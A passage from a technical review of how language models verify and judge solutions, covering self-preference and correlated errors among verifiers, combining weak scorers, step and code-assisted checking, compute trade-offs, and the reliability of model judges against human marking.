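In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on nine sets of problems. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of other families. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the generator's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of other families. Larger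 verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false positive rate did not fall reliably with size and often rose, for example when DeepSeek models checked others in their family.

Reasoning training raised the average problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points and made them better verifiers of other families' solutions. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their solutions while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

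The comparison across families doesn't hold generator strength constant. When a Qwen3 model checks models from its own family, the generators are strong and their errors are subtle. When it checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker Llama models, whose errors are easier to catch and whose low accuracy leaves more room for improvement. Some of the advantage of verifiers from other families is therefore probably the effect of generator strength that *Variation in Verification* found. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Generator strength probably explains some of this result too, since the generators that most resemble a strong model are often strong.

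Two studies separate these effects better. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to medical image questions without being told which model had written each one. Even after adjusting for each verifier's leniency and how deceptive each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the verifier had written that answer itself.

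*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this from identical models to similar ones. Nine judges assessed answers by a large set of models to 8,707 questions, and the researchers measured how much each judge's answer choices agreed with each generator's beyond what their accuracies would imply. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

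In two of the three families with several sizes, the larger judge showed less of this favouritism, though it still showed some. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Gemma 2, it was 0.65 at both 9B and 27B.

A verifier from a different model family may still share many of the generator's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is the quantity $m$ in the simplified verifier. Among 71 models on four-option questions, this rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy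 added about 5.5, so two strong models from rival companies can share more errors than two weak models from the same company. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, however, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, while accuracy added little.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a relative must make up for. The simplified verifier has

$$\frac{t}{f}=\frac{v}{1-v}\times\frac{1}{m}$$

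so a relative that shares wrong answers twice as often as an outsider needs twice the odds of solving the problem to be equally useful. For the open models, $m$ was about 0.40 for an average unrelated pair, and adding the two effects of kinship gives 0.54. The relative's odds must then be 1.36 times as high. If the outsider solves 70% of the problems, the relative has to solve 76%, a lead that a much larger model could easily have. Very close relatives are another matter. Two Llama models, one built on the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Against an outsider at the 60% average, a relative like that would need to solve 79%.

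The estimate leaves out the reasoning, which a real verifier also reads, and the verifier may be more likely to accept a solution whose reasoning resembles its own. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would give the same solutions to a large model related to the generator and to unrelated models of various sizes. For likelihood scores, however, Gorbett and Jana found that unrelated models of the generator's size were among the best scorers on multiple-choice questions.

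*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's review of its own work with reviews by other models, in a small test using newer models. The 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, contained 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 did not find significantly more of them than Claude did in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude. However, the two strong reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.4, found partly different errors. One review by each caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, though two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Planted errors are a lenient test for a model reviewing its own work, because they are not the mistakes it would naturally make and overlook.

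A model can also get better at judging its own work without an outside judge, if the check brings in something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists possibilities including disagreement among several attempts, a source looked up to settle a particular claim, and checking procedures written by people.

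## Can more checking replace a larger scorer?

A designer who has only small scorers can combine several, let one check at greater length, or give one a tool such as a code interpreter. All of these take extra computation, so they should be compared with using a larger scorer, and with generating more candidates, for the same amount of computation. The experiments in this section use generators and scorers from 2024 and early 2025.

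### Weighting many weak scorers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 open models, some of them reward models and others general-purpose models that give a verdict. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores, but the models' accuracy varied by up to 37.5 percentage points, and a plain average gives the bad ones as much weight as the good ones. Using the correct answers to set the weights improved selection by up to 11.2 points over the plain average. Weaver tries to find good weights with very few of those answers.

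It first converts every score to "accept" or "reject". Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are correct, and suppose scorer $k$ accepts a correct solution with probability $t_k$ and a wrong one with probability $f_k$. If the scorers make their errors independently, the odds that a solution is correct are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{k\text{ accepts}}\frac{t_k}{f_k}\;\prod_{k\text{ rejects}}\frac{1-t_k}{1-f_k}$$

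Each acceptance multiplies the odds by $t/f$, which also determines the upper limit in the earlier success formula. Weaver keeps the solution with the highest odds.

Without labels, nobody can measure $t_k$ and $f_k$ directly, but Weaver infers them from how often the scorers agree. Under the same independence assumption, the covariance between the verdicts of scorers $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

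With three scorers, $C_{12}C_{13}/C_{23}$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)(t_1-f_1)^2$, which gives the difference $t_1-f_1$ once $\pi$ is known. The share of solutions that scorer 1 accepts then gives $t_1$ and $f_1$ individually. Weaver fits all the pairs at once, using labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate $\pi$ and set the acceptance thresholds. Most of the scorers must also be better than chance, because the covariances would be the same if every scorer were worse than chance by the same amount.

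The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 solutions per question.

| Selection method | 8B generator, scorers up to 8B | 70B generator, scorers up to 72B |
|---|---|---|
| First solution, no selection | 47.2% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 57.2% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 53.9% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 70.0% | 87.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 97.4% | 91.9% |

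With only small models, Weaver came within about two points of the 70-billion-parameter generator's majority vote. With the larger models, it slightly exceeded the single-answer average of 86.7% from OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. But the generator and the scorers changed together, so the table does not show whether many small scorers can replace a large one. Testing that would require comparing the 8-billion-parameter scorers with a single 72-billion-parameter scorer on the 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions. The perfect scorer's higher figure for the smaller generator probably reflects lucky guesses, since 100 varied attempts at a multiple-choice question will usually include the right option.

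Weaver also depends on discarding bad scorers. On GPQA, accuracy was 52.0% with all the scorers and 72.7% without those that accepted or rejected nearly everything. Iyengar's figure for Weaver on GPQA was only about 43%, so the gain may not hold in a different set-up. Weaver's average over the four benchmarks was 84.5% when $\pi$ was estimated from labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%.

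### Why shared errors limit the gain

Suppose three scorers each accept 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and 30% of solutions are correct. If their errors are independent, three acceptances multiply the odds by $2^3=8$, and the probability that the solution is correct rises from 30% to 77%. If the three always give the same verdict, the second and third add no information, so the odds only double. The probability is then 46%, but a system that assumes independence would still calculate 77%.

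Shared errors also distort the weights. Two scorers that make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, which raises $C_{12}$. The formula then overestimates how well both separate correct from wrong solutions, and underestimates how well a third scorer with different mistakes does so. The most useful scorer can therefore get too little weight.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared five judgements from one model with one judgement from each of five models. On GPQA, the best single reward model selected a correct solution for 58.4% of the questions. Scoring with the same model under five different prompts gave 55.3%, while combining the five most accurate reward models gave 64.1%. For general-purpose models used as judges, the figures were 61.1%, 57.2% and 65.2% respectively. The researchers used the correct answers to pick the best models, so the absolute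 figures are optimistic, but the comparison suggests that rewording the prompt does little to correct a model's mistakes.

The earlier figures on pairs of models showed that different models also choose the same wrong answers. When the researchers increased the number of scorers from one to fifteen, accuracy rose by at most 8.5 points, and later additions helped less. They attribute this limited gain to biases the scorers share on hard questions.

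They also report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the scorers' outputs and take it as a sign of diversity, but it may instead be a sign that the scorers are weak. Two good scorers should agree fairly often, because both should give high scores to correct solutions. If half of the solutions are correct and each scorer accepts half of them, the correlation under independence is $(t-f)^2$, so a value of 0.03 would mean that $t$ exceeds $f$ by only 0.17. The relevant test of diversity is whether the scorers still agree when all the solutions are wrong.

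### Checking each step separately

A single scorer can also check more thoroughly. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* gives a reasoning model the problem and the earlier steps, then prompts it to examine one step at a time and write out its reasoning before each verdict. The models had no training as checkers. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step.

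| Checking model | One check of the whole solution | Vote of eight whole-solution checks | One check per step | Vote of eight checks per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | not reported | 60.0 | not reported |

The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so the two middle columns use about the same amount of compute. Checking every step once worked better than checking the whole solution eight times, probably because it forces the model to evaluate steps it would otherwise pass over. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored slightly higher than a 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM), which scored 78.3 without generating any text. With eight checks per step, the reasoning model led by 4.5 points.

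Comparisons within a model series are less favourable to small scorers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 with one check of the whole solution, and the 32-billion-parameter version almost matched it by checking each step. But if all the checks are equally long, the smaller model needed about 3.4 times as much computation (7.56 × 32 / 72). The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 73.7 with about sixty checks per solution, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 75.5 with a single check.

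The researchers also used these scorers for best-of-N selection, averaging accuracy over three generators and seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Without selection, a single solution was correct 38.2% of the time.

| Scorer | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| 72B PRM | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| 7B reasoning model, whole-solution check | 48.7% | not tested |
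| 32B reasoning model, whole-solution check | 51.1% | not tested |
| 7B reasoning model, whole-solution and step checks | 50.1% | not tested |
| 32B reasoning model, whole-solution and step checks | 52.0% | not tested |

With eight candidates to choose from, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned before judging chose slightly better than a PRM ten times its size. Increasing the reasoning models from 7 to 32 billion parameters still added about two points with either way of checking.

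Some of the advantage of step checks came from how solutions were divided into steps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked the steps for the reasoning models, whereas the PRMs in the table used simple rules such as splitting at blank lines. When the 72-billion-parameter PRM used the steps marked by Qwen, its accuracy with eight candidates rose from 48.2% to 49.9%, almost matching the 50.3% that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached with step checks alone. The smaller reasoning model therefore also relied on a 72-billion-parameter model to divide the solutions. Whole-solution checks don't need this division, and they selected better solutions than step checks alone.

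Longer checking helped more on subjects the PRMs had not been trained on. On economics, engineering and law questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy from 51.2% to 58.3% with eight candidates, while the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached only 53.3% with 64 candidates.

Step-by-step checkers are strict. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had false positive rates under 4%, but they also rejected many solutions with correct final answers. The researchers read 90 such rejections by the smaller model and found that 44.4% of the flagged steps did contain an error. In those cases the checker was right about the reasoning, but grading by the final answer alone counts the rejection as a mistake.

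### Adding a code interpreter

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to check each step by first reasoning in words, then writing a short program to test it. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text before the model gives its verdict.

The training labels depend on how much a step changes the chance of success. Let $m_t$ be the share of completions that reach the right answer from the text before step $t$, and $m_{t+1}$ the share after it. The step counts as good if

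$$\frac{m_{t+1}}{m_t}\ge 0.8$$

so it may lower the chance of success by up to a fifth. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example checks, and the researchers kept a solution only if its verdicts matched these labels at every step. This removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples.

| ProcessBench F1 | One check per step | Eight checks per step |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
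| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same examples scored 60.0 when it answered without writing out a check first, so writing out the check added about 15 points. With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM also beat the 72-billion-parameter PRM's score of 78.3.

How well repeated checks replace a larger model depends on how accurate the smaller model is with a single check. Taking a vote across several checks removes occasional mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Eight checks by the 7-billion-parameter verifier beat one check by the 32-billion-parameter version, using about 1.75 times the computation if the checks are equally long. Eight checks by the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier took about 1.7 times the computation of one check by the 7-billion-parameter version and scored almost 12 points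 lower. On the school mathematics part of the benchmark, the smallest model's score fell slightly with eight checks, from 52.8 to 51.3.

Most of GenPRM's gain came from the reasoning in words. With eight checks, Zhao and colleagues' verifier scored 78.8 when trained only on that reasoning and 69.6 when trained only to write and run code. The full method scored 80.5, or 79.3 when the verifier stopped before writing code.

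Code matters more for very small models, which often fail at arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models to verify sums of three-digit numbers. As the sums included more numbers, the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the three-billion-parameter model's held steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

T1 therefore puts a filter in front of the scorer. The small model translates a solution into a program, runs it and compares the output with the solution. If they don't match, the solution's score becomes zero. A PRM or generative verifier scores the rest, and the system adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer. Small models learned both tasks from the outputs of larger ones.

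The filter and the scorer must both accept a solution, so if their errors are independent, their ratios $t/f$ multiply. Suppose a scorer has $t=0.8$ and $f=0.4$, and a filter passes 95% of correct solutions and half of the wrong ones. Together they have $t=0.76$ and $f=0.2$, which raises the ratio from 2 to 3.8. Independence is more plausible here than for two language models, because an interpreter doesn't make a language model's arithmetic mistakes. The errors may still be correlated, though, since the small model writes the program and may copy a wrong assumption from the solution into it.

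On MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter generative verifier with the filter selected solutions better than an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The filter's benefit shrank as the verifier grew but did not disappear. The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, on problems of moderate difficulty. It made results worse in geometry and on the hardest problems, where calculation is less often the difficulty. It also cannot restore a correct solution it has rejected.

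Kang and colleagues also offer a proof that a verifier checking sums without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the largest number, while a verifier with a tool needs to memorise none. The proof treats addition as a table of facts, although a model could learn the method instead, and it assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly. The measured results support T1 better than the proof does.

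### What a check costs

Multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it processes gives a rough measure of computation. The next table applies this measure to a 1,000-token solution and a 3,000-token written check. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* uses the same lengths in a worked example, but it counts only the tokens that models write, so a PRM would count as using no computation. The table also counts the tokens read from the solution. Each figure is the number of extra solutions the generator could write with the computation needed to score one.

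| Scorer | 7B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4B scorer, reads only | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 7B reasoning model, one written check | 4 | 0.4 |
| 72B PRM, reads only | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| 32B reasoning model, one written check | 18.3 | 1.8 |

Checking therefore takes little compute relative to a large generator but a lot relative to a small one. A long check by a small model can also take fewer total operations than a single reading by a large one, though the large model may still finish sooner.

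T1's code filter adds only about 14% to the computation needed for a written check. With the one-billion-parameter model, each solution took 574 tokens, its verification 4,431 and the filter's code 611. An 8-billion-parameter verifier writing checks of the same length would use about seven times as much computation as the small verifier with its filter. But verification and filtering together use almost nine times as much computation as the solution. Kang and colleagues counted only the extra 14% when they adjusted their results for computation. This allows a fair comparison with the same verifier without a filter, but a majority vote, which does no checking, could have used nearly ten times as many solutions for the same computation.

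Their comparison with a larger generator has a similar problem. With the filter, a small PRM and up to 64 solutions, the one-billion-parameter model outperformed a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. Writing 64 solutions with the small model takes about 8 times as much computation as writing one equally long solution with the larger model, and the filter's programs roughly double that. The small system's advantage is that it needs much less memory.

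Weaver uses far more compute. Running all its scorers on 100 solutions took 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations). Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores, which cut the compute by about 97%, to 1.01 exaFLOPs. The 99.97% reduction they report probably leaves out the compute used to generate the solutions. On GPQA, the small model reached 71.8% after training on Weaver's scores for 80% of the questions, but only 42.6% after training on 5%, which is below a majority vote. The small model is a good replacement when a designer expects many similar questions and has enough compute to run the full system first.

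Pairing a weak generator with a strong verifier can also save tokens. *Variation in Verification* includes a case study in which such a pair matched a strong generator working alone and used fewer tokens. The saving depends on how many solutions the strong model must check. Suppose GPT-4o writes 200 tokens to check a solution and 500 to solve the problem itself. Checking three solutions would take 600 tokens, more than solving the problem, and checking 64, the number of solutions per problem in the main experiments, would take 12,800. The total also includes the tokens that the weak generator writes and those that the verifier reads.

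### When to generate more candidates instead

The success formula shows why the best use of computation changes with the budget. Suppose, using invented rates, that a generator is right 30% of the time and each solution takes one unit of computation. A quick check uses almost no computation and has $t=0.8$ and $f=0.4$. A long check uses four units and has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$.

| Budget per problem | Quick check: solutions | Quick check: success | Long check: solutions | Long check: success |
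|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 5 | 45% | 1 | 27% |
| 10 units | 10 | 46% | 2 | 43% |
| 15 units | 15 | 46% | 3 | 52% |
| 20 units | 20 | 46% | 4 | 58% |

With a small budget, generating more candidates helps more than checking them better, because a better check makes no difference when there is only one solution to choose from. The quick check's success levels off after about five candidates, and after that only a better ratio $t/f$ can raise it. If the generator used less compute, the long check would take more units and would become the better choice only at a larger budget.

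Measured results follow this pattern. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, a majority vote stopped improving at 4 to 8 exaFLOPs per question, while Weaver kept improving up to 512. They also cite earlier work, including *When to Solve, When to Verify* by Singhi and colleagues (2025), as evidence that verification can need 10 to 128 times as much computation per question before it beats a majority vote. In Fadeeva and colleagues' 2026 results, a plain vote among 25 solutions was more accurate than a PRM-weighted vote among five and used less computation.

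*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reaches a more favourable conclusion about checking. Its reasoning models did better with eight candidates than PRMs did with 64, using similar or less computation, which shows that long checks can work better than giving a PRM more candidates to rank. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, which would have used all the computation to generate solutions. The reasoning models were also never given more than eight candidates, so the experiment doesn't test how well they would detect the rare, convincing errors that appear in larger samples.

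### A procedure for choosing a scorer

A small trial can settle the choice between more checking and a larger scorer. The result depends on the generator, the problems and the number of candidates, so no published ranking of scorers is enough to decide it.

1. **Label solutions from the actual generator.** Draw several solutions to each problem, with the settings that the finished system will use, and mark them right or wrong. Many of the problems should have both kinds, since only those test whether a scorer can choose. Telling a false positive rate of 20% from one of 25% takes roughly 560 wrong solutions per scorer if the solutions are independent. It takes more if many come from the same problems, and usually fewer if both scorers judge the same solutions.

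2. **Measure errors within problems and by difficulty.** Compute $t$, $f$ and the within-problem AUROC separately for easy, medium and hard problems, using the generator's own success rate as the measure of difficulty. For new problems without labels, the number of different final answers can sometimes serve instead. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between that number and the share of right solutions on MATH-500, but only −0.09 on GPQA.

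3. **Compare small and large scorers on the same solutions.** Include the small scorer with longer checks or a tool, and record the computation that each option takes. *Variation in Verification* found that a weaker verifier can replace a stronger one where their gains are similar, which suggests a simple rule: when the gap in balanced accuracy is small, take the smaller verifier. The rule is safest when the two also have similar values of $t$ and $f$. A lenient verifier with $t=0.95$ and $f=0.45$ and a strict one with $t=0.70$ and $f=0.20$ both have a balanced accuracy of 75%. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, the lenient one gives more successes with up to three candidates and the strict one with four or more. Their ceilings are 47.5% and 60%.

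4. **Compare both with a majority vote.** Give the vote as many extra solutions as the scorer's computation would buy, and test with the number of candidates that the finished system will use. If neither scorer beats the vote, the system doesn't need one.

5. **Repeat the trial when the generator changes.** The old error rates and threshold may no longer hold. A scorer that was worth its cost with the old generator may add almost nothing with the new one.

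## When can model scores replace ground truth in evaluation?

All the trials of scorers so far used people or answer keys to determine which solutions were right. Using a model instead would be much cheaper, and many developers now evaluate whole systems with a scoring model they call a judge. But measuring a system requires more from a scorer than choosing an answer. To choose well, a scorer only has to rank correct solutions to a problem above wrong ones. A judge that measures accuracy must also accept the same share of answers as are actually correct, and a judge that compares two systems must make errors at similar rates on both.

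The large scorer in the earlier success formula accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, choosing among the accepted solutions raises accuracy to as much as 66%. But the scorer accepts 41% of all the generator's solutions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), so treating its pass rate as the generator's accuracy would give an estimate 11 points too high.

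### Why the selector should not grade its own choices

The error gets much larger if the same scorer also grades the solutions it selected. It accepted all of them, so it reports 100% accuracy when the true figure is 66%. A different judge is safer but doesn't solve the problem completely, because models share many errors. A wrong solution that the scorer accepted is more likely than other wrong solutions to be accepted by the second judge too.

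Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *STRIVE*, although they draw a different conclusion from it. They used language models to write sets of four test sentences for psychology experiments. The sentences in each set differ only in who performs an action, from a typical person to an absurd one. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball on a soccer field. An evaluator model checks each set, and the generator model revises it in response.

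GPT-5.1 gave its top grade to 28.3% of the sets it wrote in one pass, and to 75.0% after revisions guided by its own feedback. Qwen3-30B, which had no part in those revisions, gave its top grade to 51.7% of the sets before revision and 41.7% after. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator, the share of sets given the top grade rose from 28.3% to 74.5% when GPT-5.1 graded them, but only from 51.7% to 56.4% when Qwen3-30B did. When Qwen3-30B guided revisions by an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share it gave its top grade rose from 31.7% to 81.7%.

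Baghel and colleagues conclude that scores from both judges confirm the benefit of revision. But Qwen3-30B's average score rises mainly because it includes the open models, whose revisions were guided by Qwen3-30B. For the two generators with an independent second judge, that judge's scores did not improve overall. GPT-5.1's scores agree better with people's, so some of the gain may be real, but only human ratings of the sets before and after revision could show how much.

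*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports, based on production systems, that repeatedly optimising against a model's verdicts amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging them out.

### The case for model judges

Human marking is slow and expensive, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that it can't keep up when evaluation must run continuously during training or across large public leaderboards. Many tasks also have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did much to establish the use of models as judges, used mostly open-ended questions that no simple program could mark. A model judge can mark such questions. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the 2023 study found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

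The judge does not need to be the largest model available. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers now prefer smaller models trained specifically to judge, because these perform better than prompted frontier models and are less prone to common biases.

Agreement on which answer is better does not guarantee that the scores are meaningful. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, but its grades corresponded to only three levels of human scores. Absolute grades are also likely to change more than pairwise preferences when a developer replaces the judge.

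*STRIVE* measured the difference between ordering sentences correctly and categorising them correctly. Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 sentences, and six models placed the same sentences in the four categories. The table gives each model's average agreement with the human raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so it mainly reflects order.

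| Evaluator | Order: without / with reasoning | Exact category: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.797 / 0.825 | 0.488 / 0.540 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 / 0.822 | 0.528 / 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.775 / 0.805 | 0.477 / 0.506 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.785 / not tested | 0.510 / not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.799 / 0.811 | 0.511 / 0.516 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.735 / 0.763 | 0.439 / 0.455 |
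| Two human raters | 0.806 | 0.529 |

A model passed if, with 95% confidence, its agreement with people was no more than 0.05 below people's agreement with each other. Four of the six models passed on order. On exact category, only GPT-5.1 with reasoning and Sonnet 4.6 without it passed. The paper's appendix lists only GPT-5.1 as passing, but its table shows that both did. Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning just missed the threshold.

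Size mattered at the lower end, where the 4-billion-parameter model failed on everything. Results did not improve from 30 to 80 billion parameters, but these two Qwen models both use only about 3 billion parameters per token, so they differ less than their sizes suggest. Passing is a modest achievement here because people agreed only moderately about the exact category.

Likelihood scores were much less accurate than verdicts from the same model. When Baghel and colleagues ranked the four people by the probability that Qwen3-30B assigned to each one after a description of the scene, the ranking put 48% of the sentences in the right category. When they asked the same model to judge the sentences without reasoning, it put 64% in the right category. Verdicts from the smaller Qwen3-4B were also more accurate than the larger model's likelihood scores, at 58%.

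### Grading reasoning by the probability of the answer

A likelihood score can also grade reasoning when the right answer is known. *Beyond Accuracy* does this in ARIA-Rubrics, a set of six measures for models that answer questions about recordings. The model under test first describes the sounds, then analyses them, then reasons to an answer. For one of the six measures, Qwen2.5-1.5B reads this text and computes the perplexity of the correct answer after each section. Perplexity is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the answer's likelihood score, so it is 1 for a certain answer and higher for a less probable one. If a section changes the perplexity from $P_0$ to $P_1$, it scores

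$$\frac{1}{1+e^{P_1-P_0}}$$

A section that changes nothing scores 0.5, and the measure averages the scores for the analysis and the reasoning.

The evidence that this measure tracks good reasoning is weak. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.382, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). A correlation of that size would not be significant with only 18 averages, one for each of nine models on each of two benchmarks, so the data can't rule out a useful correlation either. The mean of all six measures correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.671.

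On this measure, the ranking of the models changes with the scorer, although the paper says the choice of scorer hardly affects it. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-audio ranks first with the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first with two alternatives of 1.1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Omni moves from fifth place to second with the 1.7-billion-parameter scorer. The paper tests a 32-billion-parameter scorer only on a different measure, of how substantial each section is, and concludes from this that larger models are unnecessary for both measures.

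A larger scorer would change the scale of the scores as well as their accuracy. If a section lowers the answer's perplexity from 20 to 10, it scores almost exactly 1. A larger model may already give the answer a perplexity of 1.5 without the section. Even ideal reasoning can then lower it only to 1, which scores 0.62, so the same reasoning would get a worse grade from the larger model. Using log-perplexity, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues did for training rewards, would make the grades depend less on the starting perplexity, but a scorer that already gives the answer a high probability would still leave little room for a gain.

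A larger text model would still have no access to the recording. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where a speaker comes from. The model under test lists "Indian accent" among the sounds, describes no feature of the pronunciation, and concludes that the speaker is from India. The conclusion is right, but the reasoning only repeats a label. Once that label is in the text, a scorer of any size will assign "India" a high probability, whether or not the tested model detected any evidence for it in the audio.

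Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much judges benefit from seeing the source text. They asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, whether statements followed from a source. The judges' balanced accuracies were 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, so the worst judge with the source was far more accurate than the best judge without it. Giving judges a correct reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. But for news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the source removed most of the precision gained from the source.

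### Reasoning that judges find unfamiliar

Most tests of judges use solutions written by models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 real high-school exam answers to 14 mathematics problems and 224 answers that language models wrote in the role of students. Experts marked both sets with the same rubrics, and four recent models then marked them using the rubric and a reference solution.

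| Judge | Student answers: exact mark | Student answers: off by 2 or more | Model answers: exact mark | Model answers: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

Every judge marked student-written answers less accurately than model-written ones. A second human marker gave exactly the same mark to 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and never differed by two points or more, so unclear rubrics can't explain the errors. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the largest gap in accuracy between the two kinds of answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest because it marked both badly. A test that used only model-written answers would therefore have made the best judge look much more reliable than it was with students'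 answers.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges struggle because students reason in ways that models find improbable. To measure this, they gave Qwen3-8B the solution up to a certain point, $C$, and took the highest probability it assigned, as the next token, to any token in the student's following step $s$:

$$LL(s)=\max_{v\in s}\;p(v\mid C)$$

For passages with errors, the average was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. The difference was in the same direction with two other models of about the same size and with ordinary perplexity.

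Style alone does not explain the difference. Rewriting 72 badly marked student answers in a standard format still left 88.9% of the marks off by at least two points, and it made the students' steps even less probable. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify each answer before marking it made large errors more common.

The study still does not prove that improbable text causes the marking errors. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors, 26 involved how heavily to penalise a mistake, often because the model gave credit for later steps when the human markers had not. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The cause may instead be that students leave more half-finished arguments, which are harder to mark. All the models used to measure probability had about 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether students' steps would be more probable under a larger one.

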